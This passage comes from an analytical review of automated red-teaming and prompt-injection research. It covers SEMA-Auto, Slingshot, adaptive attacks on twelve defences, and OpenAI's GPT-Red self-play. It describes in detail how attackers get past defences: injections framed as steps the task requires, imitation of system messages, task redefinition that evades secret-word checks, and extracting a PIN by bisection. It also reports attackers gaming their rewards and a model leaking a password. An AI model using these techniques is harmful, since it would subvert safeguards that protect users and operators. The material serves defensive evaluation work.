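Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach the attacker when to stop. Within one or two updates, it either always stopped after its first message or never stopped at all, a failure that Feng and colleagues call decision collapse. The untrained model was poor at recognizing success. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that met the request but added a disclaimer. Bonuses for stopping at the right time didn't help, because once no attempt in a GRPO group stops, none receives the bonus and it has no effect on the update.

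The remedy was to teach the decision by ordinary supervised training, in which the right answer is known. The researchers had the model write plans for whole attacks, ran these against the target and scored each reply. A score of 0.9 or more meant that the attacker should stop. They trained the model on these labelled conversations, then continued with reinforcement learning for the messages and supervised training for the decisions, adding the two objectives:

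L_total = L_RL + α · L_DS

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_DS measures how often and how badly the attacker's decisions differ from the correct ones, and α, set to 0.007, keeps the second term small. In tests of different α values, decision accuracy rose from 0.597 with no supervision, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, to as much as 0.921.

On AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests, SEMA-Auto succeeded in 82.6% of conversations on average over five targets and used 2.7 turns. SEMA, which several of the same researchers built earlier, reached 74.5% with seven turns, and TRACE reached 53.5%. SEMA and SEMA-Auto both outperformed TRACE even though they give every message in a conversation the same credit, so careful credit evidently isn't necessary for a strong attacker, although it might improve one.

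SEMA writes all seven messages before the conversation begins and never sees a reply. The averages above count only the final reply, so an attacker that gets a harmful reply early but not at the end is scored as failing. When Feng and colleagues counted a harmful reply at any turn, SEMA reached 88.6% on AdvBench and SEMA-Auto 87.0%. SEMA-Auto's lead on AdvBench therefore came from stopping at the right point rather than from adapting its messages to the replies. On HarmBench, which neither attacker had trained on, SEMA-Auto still led by 88.8% to 83.8%.

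This is also one of the few studies with targets from 2026. Attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did badly against newer, better-protected models, and SEMA-Auto's success rate never exceeded 18.7% against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Feng and colleagues then trained it against each of these models and against GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. Its success rate on AdvBench then ranged from 61.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 76.9% against GPT-5.4. On HarmBench, it succeeded in 38.4% of single conversations with GPT-6 Astra. When it had ten conversations per request, at least one succeeded for 74.2% of requests.

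Such training is easy to notice. At the paper's settings, it takes roughly 35,000 conversations about harmful requests. An outsider would have to send most of them through the provider's paid interface, and the provider could block the account before the attacker has learned much.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these success rates depend on a model to judge whether a reply was harmful. As precautions, Guo and colleagues used one judge in training and another in testing, and had three people rate the replies in 30 conversations. Their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.747, although 30 conversations is a small sample.

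Feng and colleagues scored the same attacks with three judges, and their results sometimes differed widely. One attack, FlipAttack, applies a fixed disguise to each request. Against Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, its success rate was 75.6% according to Qwen3 Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier, 1.3% according to the HarmBench Classifier, and 1.0% according to GPT-4o-mini.

A constant bias in the judge would not change how attackers rank. The larger risk is that an attacker learns during training to exploit its own judge's mistakes. TRACE uses the HarmBench Classifier both to reward the attacker and to end conversations, while SEMA-Auto learned from a different model's scores. The table gives success rates on AdvBench for both attackers, each trained directly against the target in its row.

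| Target | TRACE, HarmBench Classifier | TRACE, GPT-4o-mini | SEMA-Auto, HarmBench Classifier | SEMA-Auto, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 68.5% | 11.0% | 90.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 8.1% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.7% | 19.0% | 86.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 4.2% | 63.1% | 61.0% |

Against GPT-5.4, the two judges' scores agree for SEMA-Auto but differ by 63 points for TRACE. GPT-4o-mini is the stricter judge overall, but strictness alone can't explain a gap that appears for only one attacker. Most likely, TRACE learned to produce replies that its own judge overrates. Feng and colleagues, who have a competing system, trained this version of TRACE, so He and colleagues might have got better results by training it themselves.

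Even when judges agree that an attack succeeded, the result can be disputed. Feng and colleagues print five conversations that all three judges counted as successes. In the one with GPT-6 Astra, the request was for a tutorial on acquiring and using guns illegally. The model described its answer as a non-operational overview, and the part of its final reply that the paper prints lists familiar categories of gun crime without instructions. A developer might reasonably call that answer safe. The judges also disagreed about how often attacks succeeded. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto's success rate against GPT-6 Astra was 38.4% according to the HarmBench Classifier and 18.9% according to GPT-4o-mini.

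For the same reasons, success rates from different papers can't be compared directly. All three groups ran ActorAttack, an untrained method, on HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues reported a success rate of 12%, He and colleagues reported 30%, and Feng and colleagues, who had switched off one of the method's components, reported 10%.

### Slingshot: borrowing another agent's tools

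When the goal is an action, a program can check whether it happened. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, used such checks to train Slingshot, an attacker with no tools of its own that talks an agent into making a forbidden tool call. They call this a tag-along attack because the attacker relies on the agent's permissions. Unlike indirect prompt injection, it doesn't involve tampering with anything the agent reads. The attacker writes to the agent, as a customer or another company's agent might, and the agent can't ignore the messages because its job is to handle them.

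The experiments used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The target was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B, and the attacker was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker was told what kind of environment it was in, but it had no list of the tools and saw only the target's messages and shortened tool results. A typical goal was to obtain a customer's passport and identity numbers.

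Whether a text is harmful depends on how detailed and accurate it is and on how the reader takes it, and a judge can get any of these wrong. Checking a tool call only requires confirming whether it took place with the specified details. This check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and can't be fooled by wording. An attacker rewarded this way can raise its score only by getting the target to make the call.

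Slingshot's full reward is less pure than this suggests, because successes are rare at the start of training and a bare pass or fail would teach the attacker little. It is

R = (R_success + R_shape) · P_quit · P_refusal · P_gibberish

R_success is 1 if the check finds the forbidden call and 0 otherwise. R_shape is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how coherent the attempt was. The other factors are penalties, equal to 1 when they don't apply. A refusal anywhere in the conversation halves the reward, gibberish cuts it to between a tenth and a fifth, and the reward is multiplied by 0.4 if the target ends the conversation. Without penalties, a failed attempt that the judge rates as perfectly coherent therefore scores 1, the same as a success rated 0. Even so, most of the attacker's performance came from the checkable part of the reward. An attacker trained without the judge's rating still reached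 58.5% on the test tasks, compared with 67.0% for the full system.

Nellessen and Kachman also trained their attacker against two versions of the target at once, one with ordinary instructions and one told to treat every message as potentially malicious. An attacker may learn tricks that fail elsewhere if it practises only on an easy target, and may never succeed if it practises only on a hard one. Training took about 39 hours on four graphics processors and used no examples of successful attacks.

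To choose the tasks, the researchers ran an untrained attacker 100 times on each of 575 candidates. They trained on 70 tasks where it succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts. They tested on 41 others where it succeeded at least once but in no more than 6% of attempts, and where most failures were explicit refusals. On those 41 tasks, the trained attacker succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model instructed to attack but not trained. The target refused 10.0% of the trained attacker's attempts, down from 66.8% for the untrained one.

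The baseline is low partly because the researchers picked tasks on which an untrained attacker nearly always fails. They also produced the 575 candidates by changing a file name or document type in a smaller set of scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks. These choices make the difference larger than it would be on a random set of tasks, but they can hardly account for an increase of 65 points.

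On tasks solved at least once in a hundred attempts, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Across all tasks, the success rate for ten attempts was 80.4%, so although most tasks were solved almost immediately, roughly a fifth were not solved within ten attempts.

Checking tool calls shows what the target did, but not whether the action was wrong. For example, one forbidden action was sending a colleague a set message, which would be harmless with the right authorisation. The target's instructions also stated that it could not ask for verification. A real agent could ask the account's owner before releasing a password, so the experiment left out an obvious defence.

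### Transfer to other agents

Nellessen and Kachman then used the attacker on other companies' models without training it further. The middle column shows the better of two untrained attackers. One was told only the goal, and the other was also told to be strategic and stealthy.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
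| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The trained attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an untrained attacker that was told only the goal already succeeded 40.7% of the time. Much of the weakness was that Gemini often did these tasks for anyone who asked. Against DeepSeek V3.1, training more than doubled the success rate.

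Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in text marked as data, was more than three times as vulnerable to Slingshot as the original. Slingshot's attacks arrived as ordinary user messages, so the protection didn't apply, but that doesn't explain why the model became more vulnerable. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against one attack may weaken a model against others. The untrained attackers also did far better against Meta-SecAlign-8B than against the original, so the model seems to have become more likely to comply in general. Since this is a single pair of models, another part of Meta-SecAlign's training could also be the cause.

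Slingshot did worse than an untrained attacker against the last three models in the table, and GPT-5 nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts. But Yin and colleagues had far more success with an attacker trained directly against GPT-5 nano. SEMA-Auto similarly had little success against well-protected models until it trained on them. Resisting attacks developed against other models is therefore a weak test of a model's safety, just as beating old attackers was for the Go programs that lost to new ones.

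The targets were also old or small. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Qwen2.5-32B was far from the strongest model available when the paper appeared in February 2026. Slingshot, DialTree and SEMA-Auto all use attackers of seven or eight billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about attackers trained at frontier scale, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

### Short commands or gradual conversation

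Slingshot learned to send short messages of about 70 tokens, written like instructions to a computer system, rather than the complex persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected. An attacker limited to one message did almost as well in training as one allowed three, with peak success rates of 73.1% and 77.4%. DialTree's attacker, by contrast, opened with harmless requests, moved gradually towards the goal and did better with five turns than with one.

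The task is the most obvious difference. A tool call takes one step, and the target already has the permissions, so the attacker only needs it to comply once. A long harmful text requires many details from the target, and the attacker can use each answer to set up the next request. Slingshot's untrained baselines support this explanation. Against DeepSeek V3.1, an attacker told only the goal succeeded in 26.1% of attempts, while one told to be strategic and stealthy succeeded in 9.5%. The more direct attacker also did better against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta-SecAlign-8B. Neither attacker had been trained with a reward, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

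The reward does affect the length of attacks, though. Feng and colleagues varied the score that counts as success for the same task and target. SEMA-Auto learned attacks that averaged 1.02 turns with a threshold of 0.7, and 2.47 turns with a threshold of 0.95. All of the attackers they compared ended training with nearly the same reward. A stricter threshold produces longer attacks because the attacker has to continue after a modest reply that a lower threshold would count as success. Slingshot's reward also favoured short attacks, because it halved the score of any conversation that contained a refusal, even if the attack later succeeded. He and colleagues found that attackers could often recover from early refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of Slingshot's target, so the penalty may have discouraged conversations that would have worked.

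The attackers also had different starting points. Before reinforcement learning, DialTree's attacker learned to imitate multi-turn conversations, and SEMA-Auto's learned from multi-turn plans it had written itself. Slingshot's attacker had no such examples, and in its three-turn training each message was limited to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a cover story.

SEMA-Auto used an average of 2.7 turns against a weak model and 6.3 against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the hardest target in that comparison. Part of the increase comes from failed conversations, which tend to run to the turn limit. Slingshot's short commands almost never worked against the most resistant agents, but nobody has tested whether an attacker that took more turns would have done better with the same agents and goals. The separate effects of task and target will remain uncertain until someone trains one attacker on both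 kinds of goal, against one target and with the same turn limit. The effect of the reward is better established, because Feng and colleagues changed only the reward.

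## The same defences tested with fixed prompts and with adaptive attackers

Developers often add protections to a model after its safety training, such as extra instructions, a filter or another round of training. Papers that propose these defences usually test them on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

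### Four ways of attacking

Nasr and colleagues used four methods. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the promising attempts and builds new ones from them.

Gradient methods such as GCG need white-box access. They are also unreliable on language models, because text can change only in whole tokens and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues used gradient methods against only one defence.

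Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had used only gradient-based attacks. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, optimising a string of tokens for each of 100 test cases. These attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence, although ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the agents with no defence. One of the eight defences was a detector from the company Protect AI, which Nasr and colleagues also tested. It flagged 61% of the ordinary injections, but at most 10% of those optimised to mislead both the detector and the agent. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much the defences interfered with normal use.

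For the reinforcement learning attack, Nasr and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In each session the model made five attempts, revising them as it saw the target's output and its score. GRPO updated the model's parameters between sessions, over 32 sessions per test case.

The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, and another model rated each result from 1 to 10. A database kept the best attempts of different lengths and kinds so that the search didn't settle on one idea too early. The search could send up to 800 queries per case and didn't change any model's parameters.

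The fourth method was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competitors wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text.

### Why each kind of defence failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are prompting defences, which change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special symbols, so that the model can treat it as data, not instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are meant to stop an injection from distracting the model from the user's task. But successful injections often presented the unwanted action as a step the task required, so a model that concentrated on the task carried out the action too.

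Meta-SecAlign is a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in text marked as data. The injections in its training data followed templates, and the training tasks did not involve tools. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version as an agent, the search succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, an earlier training defence, the trained attacker succeeded mostly by imitating system-level messages, which the model treats as more trustworthy than data.

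A filter is a separate model that checks the text going into or coming out of the main model. PIGuard is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and it blocks any text it flags as an injection. Many of the injections that got past the filters read like routine office notes. A filter can't distinguish a legitimate request from an injection in such a note without its context, and a stricter filter also blocks more harmless text.

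The last family of defences relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming document. If the model fails to repeat it, the model has probably followed an instruction in the document, so Data Sentinel flags the document. The trained attacker evaded this check by redefining the terms of the user's task. In one test, the user wanted texts sorted by sentiment, and the attacker tried to get them sorted into spam and non-spam instead. The target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the secret-word check did not detect the attack.

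The attack figures in the table come from 80 AgentDojo cases, while the share of normal tasks completed comes from the whole benchmark. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo. The number of queries is the median for cases where the search succeeded. MELON is another secret-knowledge defence, and Model Armor is Google's commercial filter.

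| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
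| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Spotlighting hardly affected even the fixed attack on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues mention an attack success rate as low as 1% for prompting defences, but that figure comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, which had already brought the rate down to 5%. The choice of model can also hide a defence's weakness. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without any defence, so any defence added to it would have scored perfectly on that test. The search still succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

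Some defences hindered the search. It needed a median of 14 queries against the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, the same model with extra training. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. These figures are the main exception to Nasr and colleagues' general result. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

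### What reinforcement learning and people achieved

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack four of the twelve defences. It defeated Data Sentinel and succeeded in every StruQ case they tried. On HarmBench, it succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and in 98% against RPO, which adds a protective prompt optimised on known attacks. A gradient-based attack succeeded in 96% of cases against RPO.

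Against Data Sentinel, the attacker scored low at first because the target rejected all of its simple attempts. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence. Against StruQ, it also found a way to raise its score without defeating the defence. The score depended on how likely the target was to write a certain phrase, and repeating a string many times raised that likelihood. The researchers' manual check was meant to exclude such cases.

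They don't report testing both reinforcement learning and search against the same defence, so their results can't show which is stronger. Yin and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing trained and untrained attackers against the same defences on a small Qwen model. The rates below are averages over thirteen benchmarks.

| Defence | Accuracy on normal tasks | Better of two fixed attacks | Best untrained adaptive attack | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
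|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 74% | 76% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 26% | 45% | 52% | 63% |

Most of the increase comes from using an attacker that adapts, even without training. Training the attacker adds some further increase against PIGuard and Data Sentinel, the two most resistant defences in the table, but little against the others.

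The human competitors defeated all 40 of their challenges, although nobody told them which defences they faced or whether there were any. People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues note that repeated runs would probably have improved its results considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

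Most individual submissions failed. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. Against an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it cut the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%, but with hundreds of people trying, at least one person still succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked when the PromptGuard filter was on, compared with 9.3% when it was off.

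### The same attacker with one attempt and with fifteen

Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with attackers that differed from it in almost every respect. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the attacker the same and changing only how long it can adapt. In each of its 21 fixed scenarios, the target has an office task, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and the attacker controls one piece of the input. A program checks whether the target's answer contains a forbidden item or decision.

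Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, with five battles for every scenario and pairing, for a total of 945. The attacker had up to fifteen attempts per battle. It could see its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the program's feedback, while the target started afresh on each attempt. Unlike the attackers trained with GRPO, this one adapts only in context, so its parameters don't change and it carries nothing over from one battle to the next.

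| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave the range after fifteen attempts as 8.3% to 19.0%, and a later version of the paper revised it to the figures above. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended, so the last row should not be read as the maximum.

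More attempts would raise the success rate even for an attacker that learned nothing, as the calculation for repeated attempts showed. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving the attacker the same fifteen attempts but no access to its earlier ones. It won none of 36 battles, while the attacker with its history won 13. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins and GPT-5.4 in the other two, so the benefit of the history depends heavily on which model uses it.

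Jain and colleagues also turned adaptive attacks into static ones by replaying the messages from 62 successful battles unchanged against all three targets. The attacks worked in 67.2% of replays against the model they had beaten and in 11.8% of replays against the others. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 or Gemini worked against Opus only 2.7% of the time. As with Slingshot, attacks developed against other models were a weak test of a model's defences.

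### Similar totals, different weak points

Attackers had nearly the same overall success rate against Opus and GPT-5.4, and the difference is well within chance. But in one scenario, where a coding assistant has another user's password in its context, attackers got the password from Opus in 9 of 15 battles and from GPT-5.4 in one. When the test was repeated with 60 battles per model, they got it from Opus in 30 and from GPT-5.4 in 6. GPT-5.4 lost more often than Opus in two other scenarios, by approving vulnerable code in one and putting a forbidden referral code into a customer reply in the other. These differences largely cancel in the overall rate, which averages all 21 scenarios.

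In one battle, Opus refused to share the password, then printed it in an example of how to encode special characters in a database address. The transcript suggests that it treated the direct request as improper but did not apply the same rule to its own example. When reviewing conference papers, Gemini accepted forged scores that the attacker had added to an author's reply. This happened in 26 of 60 battles in the repeat, compared with none for Opus and one for GPT-5.4.

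Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the targets to trust the main material over later additions that contradict it. Across the three targets, the forged scores then worked in none of 45 battles, down from 13, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 battles with or without the paragraph. This supports the view that the two failures have different causes. The paragraph would not be expected to prevent the leaks, because the password scenario contains no conflicting claims for the target to weigh.

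The ranking of the two models also depends on where the program searches for protected text. When it searched the whole answer instead of mainly particular fields, the rate rose to 15.2% for Opus and 10.8% for GPT-5.4, reversing their order. In some of the extra cases, the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, using three times as many battles. This measure overstates the benefit of pooling the attackers, because inputs count as distinct unless their wording is identical. No two attackers wrote the same successful input, so the pooled count is the sum of the three separate counts.

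The number of scenarios in which a target failed at least once is a better measure of what pooling attackers adds. Against Opus, the pool broke seven scenarios, and so did the best single attacker. Against GPT-5.4, the pool broke nine and the best single attacker eight. Against Gemini, the pool broke twelve and the best single attacker nine. The extra scenarios reflect the attackers' different habits. In one, the target runs a shop in a game and the attacker tries to get an item for free. When attacking Gemini, GPT-5.4 won all five battles and Opus won none. But Opus won 10 of 15 such battles in a later experiment, so some apparent differences between attackers based on five battles per pairing will disappear with more battles. Safety training can also hold attackers back, because a model may refuse to write an attack that might have worked.

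### Do these tests favour the attacker?

Most real attackers have fewer advantages than the ones in these studies. Zhan and colleagues had full access to the agents and defences. Nasr and colleagues' search received the filters' confidence scores. The reward for their trained attacker used the target's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Someone who hides an injection in a stranger's email may never see what the assistant did with it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits attackers to single messages and a fixed number of queries because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may attract attention.

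Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Computer security has long judged defences against an attacker who knows the system's design and has ample computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

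The results also suggest that the extra knowledge and queries matter less than the objection implies. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Excluding cases in which the search never succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all combinations of model and defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

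The reply is convincing when a paper claims that its defence makes a model secure. It is less helpful to a company that wants to know how much harder a defence makes an attack, since a filter that doubles the number of queries an attack needs could be worth using alongside query limits. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

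Some defences survive even a determined adaptive attacker, so the test can distinguish between defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker against nine configurations meant to keep a secret. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. An ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Their finding therefore covers only defences that depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack.

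### What a fair test reports

An attack's success rate means little unless readers know what the attacker knew and had access to. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except secret credentials. Under that assumption, an attacker would know that Data Sentinel uses a secret word, but not the word itself. A report should also state whether the attacker sees only the target's answers or also its probabilities and any filter's scores.

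The number of attempts matters just as much, so a curve of success rate against attempts is more informative than a single figure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant target was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The strongest attacker, a second Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded against it 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with the largest budget. *AutoPI* (2026) also calls for every success rate to be reported with its budget, and notes that most published rates still come from fixed sets of attacks.

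Retained usefulness should be measured by how many ordinary tasks the system completes, both when nobody is attacking and during an attack. The second measurement matters because an agent that spots an injection and then abandons the user's work has still let the attacker disrupt it. The result depends on the tasks chosen. PIGuard reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half in Nasr and colleagues' test, but lowered accuracy by only two percentage points in Yin and colleagues', which used different tasks. *PIArena* (2026) found that resistance to attacks varies similarly, and that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

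A system can become more secure without becoming less useful. Jain and colleagues held a competition in which teams built defences around the same small model. Attackers beat the organisers' basic version in 29.6% of battles and one team's version in 8.5%. Both versions answered over 97% of harmless requests helpfully at the first attempt. The helpfulness results came from other scenarios and possibly from earlier versions of the teams' software, so they may not describe exactly the same systems as the attack results.

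A fair test also runs the same adaptive attack on the undefended model, to show how much the defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 99% of the time against Spotlighting and 100% of the time without it, so the defence made almost no difference. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it, which suggests that Spotlighting stopped more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

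## GPT-Red: training the attacker and the target together

Nasr and colleagues attacked finished defences. A developer can also use a trained attacker while the target is still learning, and train the target on each attack that works. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, an attacker it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use.

According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train models to resist attacks collected from human testers, prompted models or real incidents, but these collections are limited. OpenAI built GPT-Red because a trained attacker can keep producing new attacks for as long as training continues. Milad Nasr, who led the retest of twelve published defences, co-wrote the paper.

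GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. Slingshot, by comparison, trained for 39 hours on four graphics processors.

### What the attacker can change and see

Under its threat model, which defines what an attacker can do and know, GPT-Red can alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files. A tool response is what an agent gets back when it searches the web, opens an email or runs a program. GPT-Red might replace one search result or edit a market report the user downloaded for a presentation. It can't change how the search tool works or edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where users keep standing instructions for a coding agent.

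The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text its attack will replace. It can try a limited number of drafts on the target. Sometimes it then sees everything the target did, and often it also gets the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens. The threat model is realistic in what it lets the attacker alter, but few real attackers would learn this much.

Each attack has a goal that suits the task, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. OpenAI built most of these exercises from the ordinary tasks it uses to train its models. The training program pauses the target at a tool call and lets GPT-Red edit the result. The target therefore learns to resist attacks while doing the kinds of work users will give it, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming.

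GPT-Red also trains on direct injections, where it writes one message that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. In other exercises, it makes images, including a forged coffee receipt with a malicious web address, or tries to obtain harmful text through a jailbreak.

An attacker trained for reward will cheat if it can, so programs and language models check every attack against the rules. In the jailbreak exercises, they reject a message that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation. Both kinds of check can make mistakes that an attacker can exploit. In one exercise, the target had instructions not to use symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program recorded a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this one.

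### Testing drafts on the target

GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write files and run code. The other, called defender_model, takes the name of a file containing a draft attack, inserts the draft at the chosen place and runs the target. It returns what the target did, feedback from judge models and often the token probabilities. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It submits a final version when it finds the draft good enough or runs out of time.

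Wallace and colleagues tested whether this helps even without training. They had a fixed attacker, an internal model that doesn't refuse requests, attack a GPT-5-series model using either independent attempts or the same number of sequential attempts, with the earlier results in view. More attempts raised the success rate with both methods, but sequential attempts did better for the same number of queries, and their advantage grew as the number of queries increased. This agrees with the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts won none of its battles.

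Because GPT-Red can write code, it can also run small experiments. In one exercise, it wrote a script that sent the target five variants of a message, five times each. Four variants worked every time and the fifth worked once, so it submitted one of the reliable ones. In another, it found a four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers, which shows that a target can give away a secret without printing it. Guessing could take 10,000 attempts, but questions that halve the range each time need at most 14.

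### A round of self-play

In self-play, the attacker and its targets all learn. In each round, the training program first picks a task, a target and a place to insert the attack, and gives GPT-Red a goal. GPT-Red tries out drafts and submits one attack. The program discards the trial runs, so only the submitted attack counts towards the reward.

The program then checks whether the attack obeys the rules. GPT-Red gets zero reward for an invalid attack, even one that would have worked. A valid attack goes into the target's task at the chosen place, and the target continues from there.

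The program then scores the two models, usually by different standards. GPT-Red earns its reward if the target carries out the attacker's goal. The target earns its reward if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Without the second condition, the target could earn its reward by abandoning the task whenever it read something suspicious. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

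Wallace and colleagues studied this joint training in smaller runs that used only direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell as the target learned to resist it, and rose again with the next approach. Simple attempts to override the instructions appeared early, and more elaborate ones, including messages that imitate the target's private reasoning, appeared only later.

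The researchers also trained targets against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model with the defender_model tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On direct injections that the targets had not trained on, those trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This comparison is the best evidence that self-play itself makes a target more robust, because the production models differ from one another in many other ways.

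### Why one target is not enough

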